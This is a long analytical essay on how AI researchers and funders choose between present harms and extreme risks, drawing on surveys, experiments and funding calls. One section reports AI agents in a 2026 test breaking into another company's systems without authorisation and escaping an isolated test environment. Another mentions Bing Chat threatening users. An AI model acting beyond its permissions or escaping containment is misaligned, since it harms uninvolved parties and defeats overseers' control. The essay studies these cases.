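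Whether that claim decides what a researcher works on depends on how much weight she gives it. In the earlier example, one more researcher on problem A spares 1,000 people, and one more on problem B spares 1,600. If she counts each victim of A more than 1.6 times as heavily as each victim of B, she should choose A. But if the probability of B rises from 1% to 5%, one more researcher on B spares 8,000 people, and she should choose A only if she counts its victims more than eight times as heavily. Only someone who treats the duty to people harmed now as absolute can ignore the forecasts altogether. Extinction would also kill the people who are worst off today, so concern for them does not by itself show which threat they most need researchers to study.

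*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this argument on behalf of the global South. One of its authors had accused wealthy parties in the North of trying to minimise future suffering while knowing nothing of actual suffering. But the paper adds that the usual list of immediate harms does not adequately describe the region's situation either, so even someone who accepts the moral argument has to ask whose present harms researchers have been counting.

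### Present harms that may grow

Crawford and Calo ended by urging people to make sure AI's effects are beneficial before it is built further into the infrastructure of everyday life. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to systems already in use. They asked, for example, whether predicting crime from historical data leads the police to concentrate too heavily on marginalised communities. If it does, the harm could compound, because extra patrols would record more offences in the same streets, and those records would then justify more patrols.

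Narayanan and Kapoor consider larger effects, including entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in some occupations, greater inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ones, because they arise from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They cite the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation along with rapid growth of cities. They think such harms are unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious.

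This reason depends as much on how extreme the impact is as on how certain it is. Suppose a researcher cites an audit of a hiring system as her evidence and lasting inequality as her stakes. The certainty comes from the audit, but the size of the impact comes from the claim about lasting inequality, which is a forecast. Precedents like the Industrial Revolution make that forecast better grounded than one about superhuman AI, though it is still much less certain than the audit.

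In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react to unforeseeable impacts and should not rely on "the false comfort of prediction". They recommend resilience to both diffuse and catastrophic risks, which means preparing society to adapt to whatever happens. If diffuse harms are also hard to foresee, a researcher who puts them first cannot claim to understand well how they will develop.

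### How ranking by certainty can reinforce itself

Casper and colleagues also point out that evidence accumulates where researchers have already looked. They are writing about regulation, but the argument applies to research priorities too. Researchers did not choose their problems at random, so the existing evidence reflects who did the work, what they could measure and what companies were willing to disclose.

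They give the example of India. Western research on fairness in AI often focuses on race and gender, but inequality in India also involves caste, religion and 22 official languages. Suppose a funder supports research only on well-established harms. It pays for more audits of gender bias in American hiring systems, because many already exist, but for none of caste bias in Indian ones, because hardly anyone has studied it. A few years later, the gender bias is even better documented and the caste bias is as uncertain as before, although it may affect more people.

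Companies can keep a harm uncertain by withholding information. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on the choices that led to this behaviour. They also cite findings that most computer science academics have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. They infer that the field may tend to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms.

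Rare disasters pose a different problem, because a safety record can look reassuring until the first one happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The demand for certainty can also work against AI ethics. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, who dismissed policies against AI discrimination, saying there had been no "massive evidence" of it. A researcher who tells colleagues to put off studying loss of control until someone documents it may face the same argument when she seeks funding to study a less visible kind of bias.

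None of this shows that a poorly documented harm is real. Researchers could list any number of unmeasured harms and would still need a reason to investigate one before another. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify delaying rules about what developers may do with AI, but argue that it also strengthens the case for rules that produce information, such as compulsory incident reports. By similar reasoning, a funder could put most of its money into research on established harms and reserve some to find out whether uncertain ones exist.

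### When a speculative concern acquires real cases

How certain researchers can be about an impact also changes over time. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. People who worried that AI might act outside its limits now have documented cases that outsiders can investigate. If researchers had worked only on documented harms, they would not have studied this problem until there were victims.

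The cases show that AI agents can break into another organisation's systems without permission, that an isolated test environment can fail to contain them, and that hundreds of agents can take part. They do not show that agents would seek lasting power, that people would be unable to stop them, or that anyone would die. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of the agents in the Hugging Face case, so attacking computers was close to what the test required.

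The attack only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They expect organisations to discover dangerous behaviour before trusting a system with important work, and the agents did misbehave during a test. But the test harmed a company that wasn't involved in it. Evidence that AI's economic effects are normal also doesn't settle how dangerous it is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to a critic who thinks those effects look normal so far but fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many areas. It argues that governments can build resilience without restricting what companies release.

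A hypothetical calculation shows how much the cases should change a researcher's priorities. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe requires agents to act without authorisation on real systems (60% likely), then to seek lasting control (10%), and then to defeat human attempts to stop them (10%). The product is 0.6%, just under the 0.625% at which problem B overtakes problem A. After the disclosures, she can treat the first step as certain, which raises the total to 1% and puts B first.

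A colleague who already expected agents to take unauthorised actions has no reason to revise his estimate when they do. The two researchers may still disagree about whether agents could gain lasting control and how well humans could defend against them, because the cases provide much less evidence on these questions. If investigators find that ordinary security measures would have stopped the agents, both researchers might lower their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

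### What the distraction claim requires

Many people who favour prioritising present harms also argue that attention to extreme risks takes resources away from work on those harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Crawford and Calo said in 2016 that this attention was distracting researchers, while a House of Lords committee worried about it distracting policymakers. One of these claims could be true while another is false.

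In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the perceived conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings and centres on the idea of a fixed pool of attention and resources. A preprint of the chapter (Häggström, 2024) points out that attention to one field can also enlarge the pool. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 20 about extreme risks and 80 about present harms. If extreme risks rise to 50 articles and the total stays fixed, present harms fall to 50. If alarm about extreme risks also raises the total to 150, present harms get 100. Present harms lose coverage only if the total grows by less than the coverage of extreme risks does.

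The claim that extreme risks distract attention from present harms holds only if editors or legislators have little room for AI and make space for extreme risks by dropping present harms. A parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings on AI may well do this, but a newspaper can instead drop a story about something else.

Research on less-understood impacts takes money from work on present harms only if its funders would otherwise have paid for that work. This could be true of a government with a fixed budget for research on AI's effects. A donor who chose to fund AI research after comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics would probably have spent the money on those instead.

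Research on advanced AI takes talent away from present harms only if it draws people who would otherwise have worked on those harms and who are hard to replace. A computer science student choosing between a doctorate on fairness and one on controlling advanced AI meets the first condition, while a philosopher who had never considered working on bias does not. Losing the student does little harm to fairness research if fifty good candidates apply for the post, but much more if few others have her skills.

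Even when resources do move, calling the move a distraction assumes that they did more good where they were. With the invented figures used earlier, a researcher who moves from A to B spares 600 more people on average, so critics first have to defend ranking A above B.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of the claim, made by critics in the media, that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. Critics say it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, allowing companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leading politicians to concentrate on future AI.

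Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then made people worry. They add that more investment could also pay for work on current problems. One of them, Risto Uuk, is not neutral, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked the DAIR statement, but their objection about cause and effect still needs an answer.

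### Experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Another group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a uniform style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

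The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means no result was reported for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
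| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about existential risks took them more seriously, and in the first study they also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than the one in their title.

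In the third study, participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages about AI and similarly found that public concern rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation.

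*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

The experiments cannot settle the question for research funding. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a funder who gives a million dollars to one project cannot also give it to another. The participants were also members of the public who had just read five headlines. A few donors, officials and heads of laboratories can redirect a field after years of discussion without changing public opinion. To test the claim about money, researchers would have to find out what funders would have supported instead. For talent, they could ask people entering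 AI safety which other jobs they had considered and check who filled those jobs.

Häggström cites some evidence that bears more directly on resources. On a range of indicators, AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after existential risk made headlines in spring 2023. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just drawn attention to AI in general, so AI ethics might have gained even more without those headlines. He calls the evidence inconclusive and says that critics have been too quick to claim certainty.

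### Misunderstanding or real disagreement

Häggström thinks that AI ethics and AI safety should be allies. People in both fields want caution, and both groups face opposition from accelerationists, who fear that excessive safety rules will delay or prevent the benefits of AI. He says that people in AI safety almost never complain to him about AI ethicists' work, and that calls for the other side to give up public attention come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He admits that his own sympathies are with AI safety. Researchers who feel their field is losing attention also have more reason to complain than those whose field is gaining it, so the imbalance does not show that the complaints are mistaken.

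Häggström thinks it matters more whether the existential risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called it, moving resources away from it makes sense, but if it is real, attempts to silence AI safety are dangerous. He complains that critics rarely explain where the arguments for the risk go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have since offered an explanation, but people who understand it can still disagree about whether testing and gradual deployment will catch dangerous systems in time.

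Critics also doubt that the proposed alliance would last. Häggström reports that the philosopher Émile Torres thinks AI safety and accelerationism grew out of the same movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres expects safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control it. Häggström concedes that there is some support for this, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction risk and kept racing. But a shared history is weak evidence of what individual researchers will do, and some already want to slow AI development.

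In the DAIR statement, Gebru and her colleagues raise an objection that more money for both fields would not remove. They argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software seem responsible for what its builders do, and that accountability belongs with the companies. They support some of the open letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and agree that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they also refuse to leave those decisions to academics who depend financially on Silicon Valley. Their disagreement with AI safety is therefore partly about who should choose the problems, and that part would remain even if AI safety researchers accepted all their facts about present harms.

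## What researchers say moves them, and what they do

Researchers could act on the arguments for extremity and certainty, but there is little evidence about whether they do. No large survey seems to have covered how expected impact shaped AI researchers' choice of topic. Smaller studies cover related questions, such as which methods researchers use, why they neglect the side effects of their work, and whether they would work for the military. Most of these studies date from before 2025, so they describe the field's past better than its present.

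### Agreeing about a risk and studying it differently

The newest evidence comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They were recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which attracts both communities. Of the respondents, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work such as psychology or studies of how people use AI, 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions such as ethical theory.

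Respondents read four short scenarios. In the first, programmers who rely on AI assistants lose their skills. In the second, AI that works best in English speeds up the loss of smaller languages. In the third, biased tools spread inequality through courts, hospitals and hiring. In the fourth, misaligned AI takes control of humanity's future or causes extinction. Respondents rated each scenario's level of risk, which the questionnaire defined as likelihood multiplied by severity. They also rated the likelihood that the harm had already appeared, which Bo and colleagues used to measure imminence. The table shows the average ratings on a five-point scale, with each risk average covering two scenarios.

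| Scenario | Has it already appeared? | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of programming skills | 2.66 | 2.27 (average with language loss) |
| Loss of languages | 1.94 | 2.27 (average with skill loss) |
| Biased decisions | 3.07 | 2.97 (average with extinction) |
| Extinction or loss of control | 1.26 | 2.97 (average with biased decisions) |

Researchers from a mix of disciplines rated biased decisions, the standard concern of AI ethics, and extinction, the standard concern of AI safety, as riskier than the other two scenarios. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference in risk ratings between disciplines. But governance researchers saw the harms as more imminent, with an average rating of 2.58 across the four scenarios, compared with 2.12 for sociotechnical researchers and 2.02 for technical researchers.

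The two groups may agree less than their answers suggest. With about 30 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The risk rating also combines likelihood and severity, as AI Impacts' ratings of concern did, so two respondents could give extinction the same rating and still disagree about how likely and how severe it is. Even someone who expects extinction within five years would answer that it has not appeared yet.

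Respondents also rated four methods for addressing each scenario, including some methods that involved studying people. For biased decisions, for example, researchers could test whether a more transparent tool makes human judges fairer, or build mathematical fairness constraints into the AI's training. For extinction, they could interview teams whose systems had behaved in worrying ways, or examine a model's inner workings to check what drives its decisions.

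For a serious harm already under way, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that study people 0.74 points more useful than other methods, according to a statistical model that Bo and colleagues fitted to the answers. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future harms, which leaves technical researchers with almost no preference (0.09 points) when the subject is extinction. The figure for future harms is uncertain because the survey had only one scenario for each combination of risk and imminence, and interviews with developers may be a weaker way to study extinction than skill tests are to study programmers.

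Researchers can therefore largely agree about a risk and still study it differently. A technical researcher worried about biased decisions may build a benchmark, while a psychologist with the same worry may run an experiment with judges, and the two projects could lead to different conclusions about how serious the problem is. Researchers' preferred methods can also limit which problems they study, since some harms are hard to express as a score. One technical interviewee said the hard part is defining what counts as a bad output, and that their own work assumed somebody had already done so.

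### Time, money and supervisors

In every discipline, respondents said they would value research with human participants more than they currently practise it. They were keener on studies in real-world settings than on laboratory studies. People can express such a wish without acting on it, so respondents were also asked to rate what had prevented them from doing this research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators or advisers 1.7. Doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust averaged only 1.2.

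These barriers affect the choice of method rather than topic, but funding can affect both. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to give up a fully planned $300,000 or so study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, which would make the abandoned study as expensive as 300 such papers. A researcher could reasonably choose to write the papers even if they considered the study more important.

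Supervisors also strongly influence what researchers work on. One doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research, so the thesis title would give a false impression of the student's priorities. Another student, in a highly theoretical group, avoided studies with people because she feared colleagues would dismiss her work as "woman" research. Concern about careers averaged only 0.93 in the survey, but the problem could still be severe for a few people.

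The sample probably makes studies of people look more popular than they are. Bo and her co-authors all do such research, and they acknowledge that their interviewees were probably already inclined towards it. They also had few respondents from industry, where much of the most influential AI research takes place.

### Important, but set aside

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) shows a wider gap between what researchers value and what they do. The team interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. The interviews covered unintended consequences, meaning effects on society, foreseeable or not, that a researcher did not aim for.

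All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so routinely. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They usually thought about consequences only when a grant application, an ethics review or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

Some interviewees thought other people were responsible for considering the social effects of research. They described colleagues who left those effects to policymakers, and several relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems. American ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, but federal rules bar them from considering a project's wider effects on society. Other interviewees thought their work was too early or too obscure to hurt anyone, although all of them had built working systems and nine had released one to the public.

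They were also less inclined to look for harm because their intentions were good. A professor who works on language technology said it made little sense for her to worry about negative consequences, because her research was designed to reduce an existing problem. The benefit she expected was a reason both to choose the topic and not to examine it for harm. Someone who builds a tool to detect hate speech, for instance, might never ask whether a government could use it to find dissidents.

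The interviewees also blamed the pressure to publish quickly, which fits the models of scientific reward described earlier. A doctoral student said technical and theoretical obstacles always came first. A senior roboticist said junior faculty were too busy to think about these issues and that he did not blame them. Even people with time did not know how to proceed, and none had used existing brainstorming tools, such as cards that prompt designers to imagine how a product might affect different groups.

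Some interviewees changed what they worked on after their research had effects they had not intended. Eighteen had seen such effects, and 13 of them described how this influenced later decisions. Three found a new research direction and three dropped a project or an idea. One doctoral student changed topics after Reddit commenters pointed out something she had not considered. By contrast, another researcher, whose computer vision project made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

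This is some of the most direct evidence that impact affects which problems researchers choose, and it suggests that harm they have seen moves them more than harm they would have to imagine. In at least one exception, a doctoral student's adviser turned down an idea because of how people might misuse it. The adviser's expectation decided the topic, so a survey that asked only the student about his beliefs would have missed it.

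Twenty people's recollections cannot show how common any of this is. The invitation also told them the study aimed to help researchers anticipate unintended consequences, so few were likely to call the subject unimportant. Their admission that they neglected it is more convincing, because it did not make them look good.

### Motives that papers leave out

People who study AI for games often gave a different kind of motive, personal interest. *Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) examines why researchers work on AI that plays games or helps to make them. Cook contacted 114 authors of papers from two 2021 conferences and received 27 responses. When first asked to explain in their own words why they had written a recent paper, about half of the respondents mentioned personal interest. Five wanted the games industry to take up their work, and four wanted to see it applied in practice.

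Cook then asked respondents to rate the importance of several motives from 1 to 5. Personal interest scored highest, averaging 4.7, and commercialisation lowest, averaging 1.93 overall and 1.5 among those under 30. He warns readers to treat these numbers as anecdotal because the sample is small, and adds that people may not like to admit that they want money.

Cook also read the AI papers from one of the conferences to see what reasons they gave for the research, and none mentioned personal interest. Many promised to save game developers time or money, but he had never seen a paper show that automation did so. He includes his own early work in this criticism. In his first paper on a system that designs games, he said the system could ease the burden on developers, though he had no evidence for this, and left out that he simply found the question interesting. He was new to the field and chose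 reasons he had seen other researchers use. He wrote some of his later papers mainly to help him get a job, and did not mention that in them either.

Published papers are therefore poor evidence of what moved their authors, though they show which reasons authors expect their colleagues to accept. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) analysed 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and recorded how it justified its project and whether it considered possible harm.

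| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention a societal need | 68% |
| Mentions a need but does not justify the connection | 17% |
| Partly justifies the connection | 11% |
| Rigorously justifies the connection | 4% |
| | |
| Does not mention negative potential | 98% |
| Mentions it without discussing it | 1% |
| Discusses it | 1% |

About a third of the papers (32%) mentioned a societal need, and 15% made some attempt to show how the research would meet it. Only two mentioned that the work could do harm, even though the sample included research on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video. Authors most often praised their work for its performance (96% of papers), then for how well it generalised to new data or tasks (89%), and no paper mentioned justice or autonomy.

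The figures describe the field's public justifications, so they don't show that 68% of the authors did not care about society. Birhane and colleagues point out that authors write conference papers to win over reviewers and have little space. An author who chose medical imaging because her father died of cancer might write only about accuracy, while one who loves solving equations might open with a sentence about curing disease. Highly cited papers may also differ from the rest.

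The figures are also old. NeurIPS later required authors to include a section on their work's impact, then replaced it with a checklist. Papers written under such rules will mention harm more often, even if their authors' motives have not changed. Several of the people whom Do and colleagues interviewed saw these statements as a formality. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science. It leaves to future work whether the values in a paper correlate with its funding or its authors' seniority, which would help show who feels free to state which motives.

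Researchers' topics can also change faster than their curiosity probably does. Cook counted one conference series' papers on procedural generation, which uses software to create game content such as levels. None used machine learning in 2012, two of eight did in 2016, and 12 of 18 did in 2021. He thinks machine learning's exciting results explain some of this growth, but that funding, jobs and fashion also contributed. Everyone who wrote those 12 papers could honestly have said that they were interested in their topic.

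### Weather forecasts and battlefield headsets

Only one of these studies varied an expected impact experimentally, and it concerned military work. In spring 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, emailed a survey to about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, report on the 160 who responded. About 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the US Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares this survey with another and reports that both found most technology professionals willing to do such work.

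When respondents explained in their own words why someone should take on a defence project, about 65% mentioned doing good and 40% mentioned research opportunities or funding. When they chose from a list of benefits, interesting problems ranked first. The difference may be due more to the list than to their motives, because "doing good" covered answers about the country, the world and science, whereas the list divided similar ideas into options such as civic duty and influencing the department. The grouping of answers also affected which one ranked first in the surveys of researchers' worries.

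In the experiment, each respondent read about one hypothetical defence contract and said whether they would be willing to work on it. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing (18 of 21), compared with only 42% (8 of 19) of those who read about making American soldiers more effective in combat. Respondents most often reacted to the disaster-relief projects by expressing interest in joining, and to the battlefield projects by avoiding them.

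This suggests that a technology's expected use influences which projects people would accept. But the two contracts also involved different technical work. The disaster-relief project would use machine learning to forecast the weather, and the battlefield project would build augmented-reality headsets. Some respondents may have preferred forecasting whatever the purpose. A cleaner test would have offered everyone the same weather model and told half that it would guide rescue teams and half that it would help time air strikes. The groups were also tiny, and nobody had to give up a real job or salary.

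Respondents who had worked for an employer with defence contracts were more positive about defence projects, especially if they had worked on one directly. Perhaps the experience reassured them, or perhaps people who already approved of the military were more willing to take those jobs. Aiken and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Did the belief or the work come first?

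The same difficulty arises in any attempt to explain research priorities by asking researchers what they believe. If a survey found that people who work on advanced AI are more likely to expect a catastrophe than people who work on fairness, it wouldn't show whether they chose their topics because of those expectations or formed the expectations through their work.

The table shows two invented histories of 200 doctoral students, half of whom enter AI safety research and half of whom enter fairness research. It gives the number in each group who think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

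| | Students choose a topic to fit their beliefs | Students adopt beliefs that fit their topic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety students, before starting | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Fairness students, before starting | 30 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Safety students, five years later | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Fairness students, five years later | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In the first history, students already disagree when they choose a field, and those who fear a catastrophe mostly go into safety. In the second, the groups start with identical views, and their work changes those views. A survey after five years would find 80 and 30 in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. The surveys of AI researchers described earlier all have this limitation, and even a perfect response rate would not have removed it.

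Researchers' work can change their beliefs in several ways. A safety researcher reads arguments and sees experiments that a fairness researcher never encounters, and she may be right to revise her estimate. She also spends her days with people who take the danger from AI seriously. She has a personal reason to believe in it too, because if the danger is small, she has spent years on the wrong problem. The fairness researcher has a similar reason to think that present harms matter most. These influences call for different responses, because a belief is more trustworthy when it comes from learning than when it comes from self-justification.

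Sometimes a researcher's beliefs and topic have a common cause. A student may join a laboratory because it is near her family, then acquire both her topic and her opinions from her supervisor. People who stop believing in a problem may also leave the field, so a survey of the field misses them. If 40 of 100 safety researchers lose their fear of catastrophe and 30 of those 40 leave, a survey of the remaining 70 would find that 86% are afraid, while a survey of the original 100 would find 60%.

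Asking researchers for their reasons helps only a little. Someone who took the only post she was offered may, ten years later, sincerely say she works on the problem because it is important. That is her reason for staying, but it may not be why she entered the field. Cook's account of his changing motives is unusually frank, but it also relies on memory.

### A study that could tell them apart

To find out whether researchers' beliefs about risk came before their choice of topic, a study would have to question people who have not yet chosen one. It could ask students applying for doctorates in AI how likely, severe and well understood they think various harms are, and how much one more researcher could achieve. Asking these questions separately would avoid the problem with the single risk rating that Bo and colleagues used. The study would then repeat the questions every year and record what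 each student worked on. It would also need to record which posts and supervisors were available, because a student who wanted to study loss of control might take another topic if that was her only offer, whatever her beliefs.

If early expectations predicted later topics, this would count against the second history in the table, but it would not prove that expectations caused the choice. A third factor, such as having friends in AI safety, could have influenced both. To help test for causation, researchers could show a random half of the students the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament (3%) and the other half the forecasters' estimate (0.38%). All the students would then rank the same set of real research posts. Both groups would have read a true statement about the same danger, so a difference in their rankings would probably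 come from the probability itself.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the studies so far. Suppose 30% of students who see the lower figure rank a post on advanced AI first, compared with 40% of those who see the higher one. The researchers would need about 350 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also have to show everyone both figures before anyone accepted a post, because it would be wrong to let students make a career decision on half the evidence. The experiment could therefore measure how the figures affect which posts students prefer, but not what they work on five years later.

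A lottery could test whether, conversely, researchers' work changes their beliefs. If a fellowship in AI safety had 200 equally good applicants for 100 places and drew lots, the winners and losers would start with similar beliefs on average. If more winners than losers expected a catastrophe two years later, the fellowship must have changed their minds. Many of the losers might find other work in AI safety, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. We would also learn little from the lottery about people who would never apply, such as a fairness researcher who thinks the whole subject is a distraction.

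## How funders and employers turn expectations into agendas

The students in the imagined experiment would rank real research posts, which exist only if someone pays for them. Funders and employers have their own expectations of AI, and because each pays for many people's work, the expectations of a few can determine what hundreds of researchers do.

### How a warning becomes an obligation

Sociologists have studied this process in fields that had few products to sell. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that expectations drive many ventures that have no demonstrated practical value but still need continued funding from investors. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, finds that early hype in fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology often far exceeds the eventual results.

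*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of such studies. Harro van Lente, one of the paper's authors, had earlier described a cycle of promises and requirements. Someone makes a promise or gives a warning, and others respond with money and attention. The recipients then have to deliver, and the funders have a stake in the outcome. After a few rounds, people treat the original expectation as a task to complete and stop asking whether it was right.

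The warning that AI could escape human control went through each of these steps. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces it to two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Funding followed, with Elon Musk giving $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute in 2015 and Open Philanthropy making $330 million in grants by 2023. The grants paid for conferences, fellowships and new organisations, which created obligations. A training programme has to find mentors and jobs for its graduates, and an institute has to pay salaries. If the institute's founders decided that the danger was small, they would have to close it or find other work for their staff.

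Obligations make it harder for people to abandon an expectation, but they sometimes do. MIRI began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the arrival of AGI, and turned to its risks in 2005 after its staff realised that a superintelligence could cause human extinction. At the time, it had few donors and commitments. Lightcone Infrastructure became a central organisation in the field but later closed one of its core programmes because it feared the programme might have helped to accelerate AI.

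A warning would attract money and commitments in the same way whether it was correct or mistaken. The cycle is therefore no evidence that the danger is imaginary, but the size of a field is also poor evidence that the danger is real.

### What a large funder asks for

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security from 2015. It compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. It measures neglectedness by how much philanthropic money a cause already attracts, so a problem could count as neglected even if companies spent heavily on it.

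Coefficient Giving expects companies to do too little about the risks of AI because they profit from more capable AI straight away, while the risks are "uncertain, distant, and imposed on others". It treats the uncertainty and distance as reasons for a philanthropist to step in, because nobody else will, whereas someone who ranks problems by certainty would treat them as reasons to wait.

Applying the same criteria takes more judgement in some causes than in others. Coefficient Giving also funds work on lead poisoning. After Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. A funder can compare that result with the cost. No such figure exists for the probability of a global catastrophe. For such causes, Coefficient Giving relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against one another, so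 its staff's expectations matter more and there is less evidence to correct them.

Researchers first encounter those expectations in a call for proposals. According to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, the funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025, partly to gauge demand. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy's (2025) guide listed 21 research areas, with stars marking its favourites and daggers marking those where proposals would be held to a high standard. It encouraged anyone considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose a starred one. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* told newcomers to read why the funder had chosen the areas before they looked for a project.

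The symbols can change what a researcher does without changing what she believes. Suppose she thinks her project in a daggered area would spare 1,600 people and her project in a starred area 1,000, but her chances of a grant are 10% and 30%. Applying with the daggered project would then spare 160 people on average, compared with 300 for the starred one. She should apply with the starred project unless she thinks the other is more than three times as valuable. If many applicants reason like this, the funder will receive many proposals on its favourite topics, but this would not be good evidence that researchers independently prefer them.

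By 2026 Coefficient Giving was relying less on applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post on the EA Forum by one of its staff, describes a shift towards identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping that person start an organisation to fill it. The post attributes the shift to the fact that "our AI timelines shorten" while good applications for many of the gaps have not come. The staff had to close a call for proposals to make time for this. Expecting advanced AI sooner thus changed who comes up with the project. Researchers propose the projects in a call, whereas a funder that recruits a founder has decided much of what the project will be before the founder hears about it.

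The post estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A reader objected that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and that another funder had given away millions after temporary staff investigated for a month or two. The author replied that some groups want to diversify their funders, some could spend more but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, and some were waiting for staff to assess them. A worthwhile project can therefore go unfunded because nobody has had time to assess it.

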